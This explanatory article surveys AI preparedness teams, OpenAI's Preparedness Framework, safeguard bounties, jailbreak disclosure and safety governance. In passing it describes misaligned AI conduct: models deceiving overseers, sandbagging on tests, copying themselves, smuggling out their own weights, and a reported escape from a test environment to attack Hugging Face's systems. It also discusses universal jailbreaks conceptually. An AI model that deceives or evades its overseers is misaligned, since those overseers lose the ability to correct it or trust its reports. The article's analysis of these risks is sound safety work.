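# Preparedness teams at AI developers and public challenges for finding misuse risks

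## What preparedness teams and misuse challenges do

A preparedness team is a group inside an AI company that assesses whether the company's models could contribute to catastrophic harm. The name comes from OpenAI, which announced a team called Preparedness in an October 2023 post, *Frontier risk and preparedness*. In the same post, the company opened the Preparedness Challenge, a contest that asked the public how someone might use its models to do catastrophic damage. The contest was meant to help OpenAI find "less obvious areas of concern" while its employees studied the dangers it already knew about.

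OpenAI set itself three questions. How dangerous are frontier models, the most capable of their day, when people misuse them, now and in future? How can a developer monitor, predict and protect against dangerous capabilities? And what could malicious actors do if they stole a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training? Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't filter requests or close accounts. They can also remove many of the model's built-in protections, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks. Theft could therefore undo most of the benefit of a developer's protections, even if they had worked well.

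The new team was to cover personalised persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. It was also to write a policy on how the company would test for and respond to these dangers. OpenAI later published that policy as its Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

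### Misuse, threat models and uplift

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool, while misalignment is harm that comes from the model itself acting against its developer's intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, gives an example of each. In the misuse example, a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In the misalignment example, a model gives its overseers confident answers that hold up to scrutiny, although it has the information to know they are wrong. The paper separates the two because a developer can restrict a bad user's access but needs better training and oversight to deal with a misaligned model. The categories can overlap, as when a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights.

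Preventing misalignment does not prevent misuse, or vice versa. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though other techniques could in principle avoid this. A model that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a user who wants something terrible. In 2023 OpenAI presented Preparedness alongside a separate effort to align future superintelligent systems. The two overlapped somewhat, because Preparedness also covered models that copy themselves on their own initiative, which is not misuse.

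Whether a harm counts as catastrophic depends partly on where a company sets the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An ordinary online fraud falls far below that threshold, however much AI helps with it. OpenAI says it handles lesser harms by other means and set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

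A threat model states who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which step the AI would make easier. One of OpenAI's threat models concerns people with basic technical training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat and could do so only with a model's help. From this description, a team can work out whom to recruit for an experiment and what kind of help to measure, whereas a claim like "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test. Shah and colleagues also want threat models to include the expected damage, so that a developer can tell which capabilities are worth testing.

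Such an experiment tries to measure uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. A model that repeats what any search engine would find gives little uplift, even if the text looks alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which novices did biology tasks on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after statistical adjustment. The two groups did about equally well on one test, which asked for long answers about virology.

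Uplift measured in on-screen tests may not carry over to a laboratory, where much depends on manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and the models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Measured uplift also depends on the comparison. OpenAI's framework compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and this baseline stays fixed while the internet and rival models improve. It also matters who gets the uplift, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or makes existing experts more efficient.

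### Capabilities, safeguards and attacks on them

A capability is something a model can do if nothing prevents it. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capable model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, screening its answers with a second program (a classifier), banning abusive accounts, or limiting access to vetted users. A model needs a safeguard against planning a serious cyberattack only if it is able to plan one. If that safeguard is training the model to refuse, the model is safe only as long as it keeps refusing.

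Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test that follow from this. Capability evaluations show whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming shows whether they are sufficient. The evaluations depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, because a low score proves little if testers didn't try hard. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's framework has two such levels. Models that reach "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" must also have them during development.

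For several years, developers relied mainly on capability tests to judge whether their models were safe to deploy. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had until then been confident in its models' safety because their capabilities were limited. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, its case for safety depends on its safeguards, and it needs people to test them by attacking them.

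In red teaming, testers act as malicious users and, with permission, try to get past the safeguards without causing actual harm. If they succeed, the safeguards need work. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a real attacker may try much harder than a paid tester with a deadline. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, and by keeping it separate from the people who built them.

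A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Some jailbreaks work on a single question, but a universal jailbreak works across a set of forbidden questions. Universal jailbreaks are the greater concern for catastrophic misuse because building a weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack takes many steps, and an attacker could reuse the same method at each one. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

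Anyone who finds a dangerous scenario or a working jailbreak has to decide whom to tell. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when the spread of true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to get a capable person started. He adds attention hazards, where pointing to a well-known possibility helps an adversary who would otherwise have to search through many options. A published list of the most promising ways to misuse AI could be an attention hazard even if every item were already public. Bostrom also notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can signal that it is worth pursuing.

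### Three kinds of public programme

It is hard to tell what a public programme does from its name. OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge collected ideas, while the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, run by the company Gray Swan, collected attacks. OpenAI also has a Security Bug Bounty, a Safety Bug Bounty and a Bio Bounty Program, with different rules on what they accept.

An open call for scenarios asks people how someone could misuse a model. The main example is the Preparedness Challenge of 2023. According to wording quoted by the news site DIGIT, entrants had to imagine themselves as malicious actors with unrestricted access to OpenAI's speech, vision and image models. A call like this produces candidate threat models, some of which the company may not have considered. It does not show that a model can do what an entrant describes, or that its safeguards would fail to prevent it, so someone has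 to test both afterwards.

A bounty on safeguards is a standing offer to pay for a finding that meets a published criterion. The company has already chosen the harm and wants to know whether anyone can get past its defences. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing private programme in July and offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a predefined set of biosafety questions. Applicants go through a selection process and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which limits both the information hazard and what the public learns. If participants find no working jailbreak, this null result is informative only if capable people tried hard to find one.

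In an open competition, many entrants attack the safeguards of one or more models, usually over a fixed period and for prizes or a place in a ranking. Gray Swan's contest tested AI agents, which take actions such as browsing or sending messages as well as answering questions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, collaborated on the contest and helped judge it, according to the trade publication Professional Security. A competition can produce a large record of attempts, including failures if the organisers keep them, that can be used to compare models and estimate how often attacks succeed. But the record covers only the scenarios the organisers wrote and the people who took part, and a determined attacker may choose different targets and have different skills.

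### How far the software analogy holds

Bounties came to AI from computer security. A company that runs a software bug bounty lists the systems that outsiders may test and promises not to take legal action against those who follow the rules (known as safe harbour). A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately. The company reproduces it, rates its severity, pays the researcher, repairs the software and then agrees on a publication date. In 2024 OpenAI offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and a maximum of $20,000 through Bugcrowd, a platform for such programmes, and aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, puts the maximum for exceptional critical findings at more than eight times the 2024 figure.

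When several companies' products share a flaw, a coordinating body can help. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has received reports since 1988 and arranged repairs across the affected firms. Public catalogues give individual flaws numbers so that people can refer to the same defect and check whether a product still has it. All of this depends on a flaw being a definite thing that a company can find again and remove.

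Jailbreaks don't fit that assumption well. OpenAI's 2024 terms excluded model safety issues from the software bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and OpenAI (2025) also excludes them from its procedure for numbering flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted them as eligible. Some companies that explained why they excluded various kinds of AI problems said they could not consistently reproduce the behaviour or could not patch it, while others saw no demonstrable security impact.

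In conventional software, the same input under the same conditions normally triggers the same bug. Attacks on language models can be harder to reproduce because a model usually draws its answer from a range of probable ones, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI (2026) deals with this in its Safety Bug Bounty by accepting a report that planted text can hijack a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This rule makes reports easier to check, but it would be a poor measure of the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. An attack that works once in 100 attempts on average has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300, if the attempts are independent. Monitoring and account bans matter partly because they cut the number of attempts.

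Whether jailbreaks can be fixed is more disputed. A software patch can permanently close a particular hole, but a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a reworded version or a different trick. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, writing that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. They are probably right that reports are more useful than the exclusions imply. Yet they cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. With that many available, fixing one reported jailbreak is little evidence that the model resists the others.

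Other differences are organisational and could change. The same jailbreak can affect many companies' models at once, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that companies do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each one separately. The researchers built a tool that sends one report to several recipients, including the CERT Coordination Center. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute think safeguard bounties could help as disclosure has helped ordinary software. The analogy works well for handling reports, which can involve a private channel, payment and a publication date, but is weakest for deciding when a problem is over.

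### From mandate to outside check

A company's leaders first give a team a mandate, staff, access to models and some influence over releases. The team chooses which risks to track, with help from the public if it runs an open call. It then writes threat models, sets capability thresholds and tests each new model against those thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company has to build safeguards and decide whether they are good enough for release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Red teams and participants in bounties and competitions attack the safeguards before release, after it, or both, and the team has to work out what it means when they succeed or find nothing. Outsiders then examine the evidence and check whether the company followed its own rules.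 In practice, steps can repeat, since a new scenario can change the list of risks and a successful jailbreak can reopen a decision to release.

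## Setting up the team and giving it authority

A company that sets up a preparedness team has to decide what the team is for, whom to hire, whom the team reports to, which models it can test, how much it can spend, and whether it can delay a release. The power to delay gets the most attention, but the other decisions determine whether the team can gather the evidence to justify a delay.

### Designing the team

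A preparedness team's mandate can cover measurement alone or extend to safeguards. OpenAI gave its team a broad mandate from the start. In its 2023 announcement, it asked the team to assess capabilities, run internal red teaming and help forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI added safety drills to the team's duties, as well as arranging outside audits with another team. Under a broad mandate, the same people test for a danger and work on the safeguard, so they are likely to notice when the safeguard doesn't match the threat. But people who design a safeguard have a reason to think well of it, so someone else has to try to break it. A team that only measures has less of this conflict, though it may have little say in what the company does with its findings.

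The mandate must also specify which models the team can test, because a product group in a hurry could describe a new model as a small update. OpenAI's current framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, some agents it uses only internally, and major changes to existing models, such as releasing the weights. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases, so the decision isn't left to the people who want to launch.

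The team needs people who can get the most out of a model and people who know how the harm would happen, such as biologists and security researchers. Employees can work with unreleased models every day and learn their quirks. Outside specialists have less at stake in the company's success, but they need contracts, secure access and time to learn the system. OpenAI's advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, including some who know little about AI. In 2023 the company also looked for recruits among the best entrants to the Preparedness Challenge. A contest like that finds people who are good at inventing scenarios, but it is a weaker test of whether they can run a controlled experiment. Hiring can't provide all the knowledge a company needs. OpenAI stopped treating nuclear risks as a tracked category in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons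 development without classified information.

The team could report to the head of research, to a legal or risk department, or to the chief executive. A team inside research learns early what the company is training and can ask for changes while they are still easy to make, but its boss is usually responsible for how good the next model is. A risk department has less to gain from a launch, but it may learn about a model only after training ends, and its staff may struggle to argue with researchers about what a test result means. The chief executive can act on a warning at once, but investors also hold them responsible for the launch date. Wherever the team sits, a separate channel to the board would let its head report a disagreement without a manager's permission.

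OpenAI wants testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available tools, because an attacker may get past the refusals. The testers may have to rely on research colleagues to find time to train this version. OpenAI's framework also provides for tests partway through training if forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release. Early tests leave time to build safeguards, although the finished model may be more capable. But each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets Californian and European rules, limits access to authorised staff. Giving a small team standing authorisation is a reasonable compromise, because it limits access without making the team negotiate again for each model.

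The team's budget includes computing time as well as salaries, and OpenAI's record of providing computing time to another safety team is discouraging. Lawfare recounts that the company publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to Superalignment, its group working on aligning future superintelligent systems. Jan Leike, one of the group's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Fortune reported that the group never received the computing resources it was promised. OpenAI dissolved the group after its leaders left.

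A fixed share of resources should protect a team when a large training run could use every available chip, but only if someone checks that the team gets it. The right share is hard to guess, because the need for testing jumps when a model nears a threshold. Granting money on request lets the budget rise with that need, but the testers have to ask people who might prefer to spend it on the next model. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for providing the framework's resources, and the advisory group can recommend longer-term investments.

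A company can give the team a veto over releases, require a particular officer's approval, or let the team advise while leadership decides. A veto stops leaders from ignoring an inconvenient result because they have already announced a date. But it also makes testers accountable for delays caused by false alarms, which could discourage them from raising doubtful cases, and leaders who dislike the veto can appoint someone unlikely to use it. An advisory role leaves responsibility with leaders, who can weigh things the testers don't see, but they can also quietly overrule good advice. A company could reduce this problem by making every release wait for the team's report and requiring anyone who overrules the team to explain why in writing.

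### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has chosen the advisory model. The table sets out the division of work in the OpenAI framework of April 2025.

| Who | Task | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who test models | Run the evaluations behind each model's Capabilities Report | None of their own; they supply evidence |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient | Recommends, and can ask for more tests |
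| Leadership (the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates) | Accepts or rejects recommendations, accepts any remaining risk, provides resources | Decides |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Reviews decisions and can require information from leadership | Oversees; the board can reverse a decision |

Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents a committee that can't agree from holding up an urgent repair, but it also means the group can't delay a launch by withholding its recommendation. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

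The group's independence is also limited because leadership appoints its members and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI wants rotation to bring in fresh views, but the short term also makes it easy for leadership to drop a critic without dismissing anyone. Other employees can check on the process by requesting a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and by reporting suspected violations of the framework.

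The board's committee is less tied to the launch schedule. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several other executives as members. By September, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, had become its chair. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases. The directors of the company's Irish subsidiary also have an oversight role for Europe.

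Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is therefore likely to ask hard questions, but the committee gets much of its information from the leadership it oversees, and it can intervene in time only if it learns of a disagreement before the launch.

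### How other developers divide authority

Anthropic gave more of the authority to one named person. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions, oversaw the resources for carrying out the policy, and had to tell the board about violations that posed a material risk. The company's Frontier Red Team tested models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. With a single officer, outsiders know whom to hold responsible, but much depends on that person's character and other duties. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer.

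Google DeepMind relied on committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company was to draw up a response plan when tests suggested that a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability. A governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, would then review and approve the plan. If a model had reached such a level, a body of this kind also had to find the safety case adequate before general release. A committee that approves formally has more power than one that recommends, but its power in practice depends on who sits on it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council. These committees can weigh the interests of several departments, but they also make it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

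Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also published in February 2025, set out a looser arrangement. Staff from several disciplines reviewed the risks, and a leadership team could ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. Meta did not name an equivalent of Anthropic's officer. This arrangement suits a company that wants decisions made close to its product groups, and it avoids creating a safety post with an impressive title but no influence. However, outsiders can check very little, because no specific person has promised to object.

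### The OpenAI team from 2023 to 2026

The leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness team has changed repeatedly. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, led the team from its announcement in October 2023. In July 2024 the company moved him to work on AI reasoning, without a public announcement. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. In the spring of 2025 Candela left the post for what he called an internship on an OpenAI team that works on health care.

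OpenAI said at the time that it had consolidated safety governance under the advisory group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and divided preparedness work among several teams covering capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The new version of the framework, published that April, fits this account. It gives duties to the advisory group, leadership and the board's committee but does not name a team to do the testing, whereas the 2023 version assigned research, evaluation and forecasting to the Preparedness team by name.

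In February 2026, about ten months after Candela left, OpenAI again appointed a head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, lists the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems as separate posts whose holders can each propose changes to it.

Johannes Heidecke held the second of those posts from 2024 and was responsible for preparedness evaluations, among other work. Heidecke's departure became public in July 2026, when OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wired report that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety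 organisation under a research leader.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. This was weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

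An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

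In both accounts, the work continues and senior people divide responsibility for it by subject. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. The dispute is partly about what counts as a team, but OpenAI could settle the factual part by naming the team's head, members and budget. The spokesperson's statement, as Constantin quotes it, doesn't mention a head of preparedness or make clear whether the three leaders work together or only have the same boss. Distributing the work doesn't in itself violate the framework, because the 2025 version didn't commit OpenAI to having a single team.

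### One central team or experts in several

Constantin's main criticism is that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. This matters most when risks interact. One group might find that a model is good at hacking, and another that it can work for long periods without direction. Each result might be tolerable alone, but OpenAI itself warns that the combination could let a model get around the company's isolation and monitoring measures, making every other risk harder to track. A central team is more likely to consider such results together. It can also apply the same standard of proof in every field, so that "High" means something similar in biology and in cybersecurity.

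The other argument for a central team is independence. A biologist whose manager is responsible for finishing the model may hesitate to call for another month of tests. On a central team, the biologist has colleagues who face the same pressure and can help resist it, and a manager whose reputation depends on finding problems.

Supporters of distributed experts can reply that an independent team is often removed from the training work. It may first see a model a few weeks before launch, after the developer has made the important choices about training data and design. An expert who works with the training staff hears about a surprising jump in ability sooner and can suggest a change that the researchers will accept. Researchers may also trust an inspector less than a colleague who understands their constraints. A separate team isn't guaranteed influence either. Superalignment had its own name,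 famous leaders and a public promise of resources, but by Leike's account it still had trouble getting its work done.

OpenAI describes a compromise, in which the three research leaders share a head of safety, Jain, who could in principle combine all their findings. The advisory group also receives a Capabilities Report for each covered model. But Jain runs the rest of the safety work too, and sits in an organisation merged with research. The merger gives the experts much of the early access they would have in a distributed structure, but takes away some of their independence. A small central group that sets the standards, combines the results and signs the report, with specialists working inside the research teams, would probably keep most of the benefits of both structures. The group's members would need a manager who isn't responsible for the launch.

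### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies have a standard model for this problem, called the "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run the business, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who set standards and challenge the first line's judgement. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and answer to the board so that managers can't suppress their findings.

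Under the Three Lines Model, an AI developer's first line consists of the researchers who train an AI model and the product staff who release it. A preparedness team belongs in the second line, as does a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Moving preparedness experts into research brings second-line work closer to the people it is supposed to challenge. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 revision of the Three Lines Model allows companies to blend first- and second-line roles but keeps internal audit independent of management.

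This makes the third line more important when the first two are close together, and OpenAI's published arrangements look weakest there. The board's committee can review decisions, but such committees normally rely on auditors rather than replace them. OpenAI provides for legal and compliance reviews and a yearly assessment of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and outside auditors examine its security controls. But neither of its two frameworks describes an internal audit team that reports to the board on whether the dangerous-capability tests were sound and whether leaders followed the advice they received.

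With three lines of defense, each line may be less careful because it expects the others to catch mistakes. An auditor can confirm that the staff ran every required test and still miss that the tests were too easy, especially if only the people who built the AI model understand it. Three lines would help most with procedural failures, such as a skipped test or an ignored recommendation.

### Robinson's case against the culture

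David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, thinks better procedures will not be enough. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He spent three and a half years at the company and led safety reports for 12 launches. His essay in The Atlantic on October 3 argued that the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

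Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems, watching for problems and improving the protections in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Robinson writes that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. The essay cites the attack on Hugging Face. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the site InternetUA, says that Robinson wants the debate to go beyond particular rules or new laws. Robinson wants leading AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

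OpenAI replied briefly that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could have pointed out that gradual release has exposed problems no laboratory test would have found, and that its framework already requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capabilities, so its policy is not pure trial and error. But the framework is meant for harms that are immediate or can't be remedied. A company can't deal with those by releasing a product and fixing it afterwards, so Robinson's argument is strong on this point.

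Robinson wrote many of the reports that explained OpenAI's launches to the public, and so saw the schedule up close. But this is still one person's account, and "culture" is hard to test. The comparison with nuclear power also leaves out regulators, who can order nuclear operators and airports to stop. A company that copied only their internal redundancy would still decide for itself when a risk was too great.

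### Signs that a team lacks authority

Outsiders rarely see a safety team win or lose an argument, but they can look for some of the consequences, such as a cut in testing time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had reduced safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices remained rigorous and suggested that the criticism was unfair. Shorter testing can be harmless if automated tests do the same work faster, and the framework OpenAI published that month relies on such tests to keep up with more frequent releases. Shorter testing is a warning sign if the company also drops slower studies, such as laboratory experiments and expert red teaming, or if testers ask for more time and don't get it.

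A vacant leadership post is easier to observe. When the post is vacant or filled temporarily, nobody has the standing to oppose a launch, and an interim head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid conflict. A short vacancy is weak evidence of a problem, because qualified people are scarce. It is harder to blame scarcity for the ten months between Candela and Scandinaro, although OpenAI could say that the advisory group had taken over the decisions. Frequent changes of leader have a similar effect, since each new head has to learn the organisation and rebuild relationships before gaining influence. Departures for other reasons can also make staff cautious. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, which it attributed to their handling of sensitive information, may have had this effect.

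The most telling sign of how much authority the team has is that there is no recorded case of it delaying a release. A team may have no reason to object while its company's models are too weak to cross a threshold, and OpenAI judged its own models to be that weak until April 2025. Once models regularly reach High capability, years without a delayed release would suggest either very good planning or a team that lacks the power to delay one. OpenAI did pause training in 2026, which counts in its favour, but this is evidence of the team's authority only if the team's findings led to the pause.

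A developer could make its safety staff's authority much easier to judge by publishing how often they asked for more time or stronger safeguards, and how often leaders refused. OpenAI already commits to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally, and a yearly count would reveal little sensitive information. It would also help meet the standard Christiano set when he joined the board, that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

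## Choosing which risks to track, and asking the public for missed ones

Even with staff, access and a budget, a preparedness team can't test for everything. Specialists may need months to build a test for one kind of harm, and the company then has to rerun that test for every major model. Teams therefore pick a few risks to follow closely. The risks they leave out have no threshold, so no test result can require the company to act on them.

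### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published its rules for making this choice. Under the framework of April 2025, a capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe a causal path from the model to severe harm.
- Measurable: the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm at the end of the path is as large as the framework's definition of severe harm requires.
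- Net new: with the tools of 2021, nobody could have brought about the outcome on that scale, at that cost, or with that little skill.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed this list. Most of the criteria are sensible, including the last, which excludes harms that a developer can fix after they appear.

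Measurability is a stranger requirement, because it depends on how good the tests are, and an enormous risk can have poor tests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named risks that someone can measure. OpenAI could reply that a threshold nobody can test for would commit it to nothing. But the requirement means that a new danger probably starts outside the tracked list, when the team understands it least. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the tracked areas as those with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

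The company's partial answer is a second list, of Research Categories. These are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently on a test than it would in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources
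- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For the risks on this list, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on measurement and publish summaries where it can, which is a much weaker commitment than setting a threshold. The list includes nuclear weapons, which could plainly cause severe harm, so being on it doesn't mean a risk is small.

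### High and Critical

The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

In biology and chemistry, High means the model gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. Critical means the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment.

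A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting valuable software flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI measures its self-improvement thresholds against its own research. A model reaches the High threshold if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from a research agent that outperforms human scientists, or from several months in which developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in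 2024. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator because it would appear only after the acceleration was well under way.

These definitions have changed since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had levels from Low to Critical, and OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative. In 2025 it dropped Low and Medium, saying they had played no part in its work. It also split autonomy into self-improvement, which it tracks, and two Research Categories.

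Some changes of wording matter as much as the changes of category. In 2023, a model counted as Critical in cybersecurity only if it could find flaws "across all software projects". Since 2025, finding them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" has been enough, so a model can reach the threshold sooner. The 2025 version also dropped the Medium level for biology, which covered models that helped existing experts create known threats. No remaining threshold covers that case, which would be a serious gap if AI turns out to help experts more than novices.

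OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced this in August because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with monitoring, alignment and security covering training as well as release. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 framework for the definition. In that framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

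The new version isn't among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9, 2026, so the April 2025 thresholds seem to still apply, although OpenAI wrote them when none of its models had reached either level.

### What other developers track

Google DeepMind organises its list of risks around Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind has revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* three times since May 2024, and the current version separates misuse from the risks of automated machine-learning research and misalignment. In an April 2026 update to its earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it was adding Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

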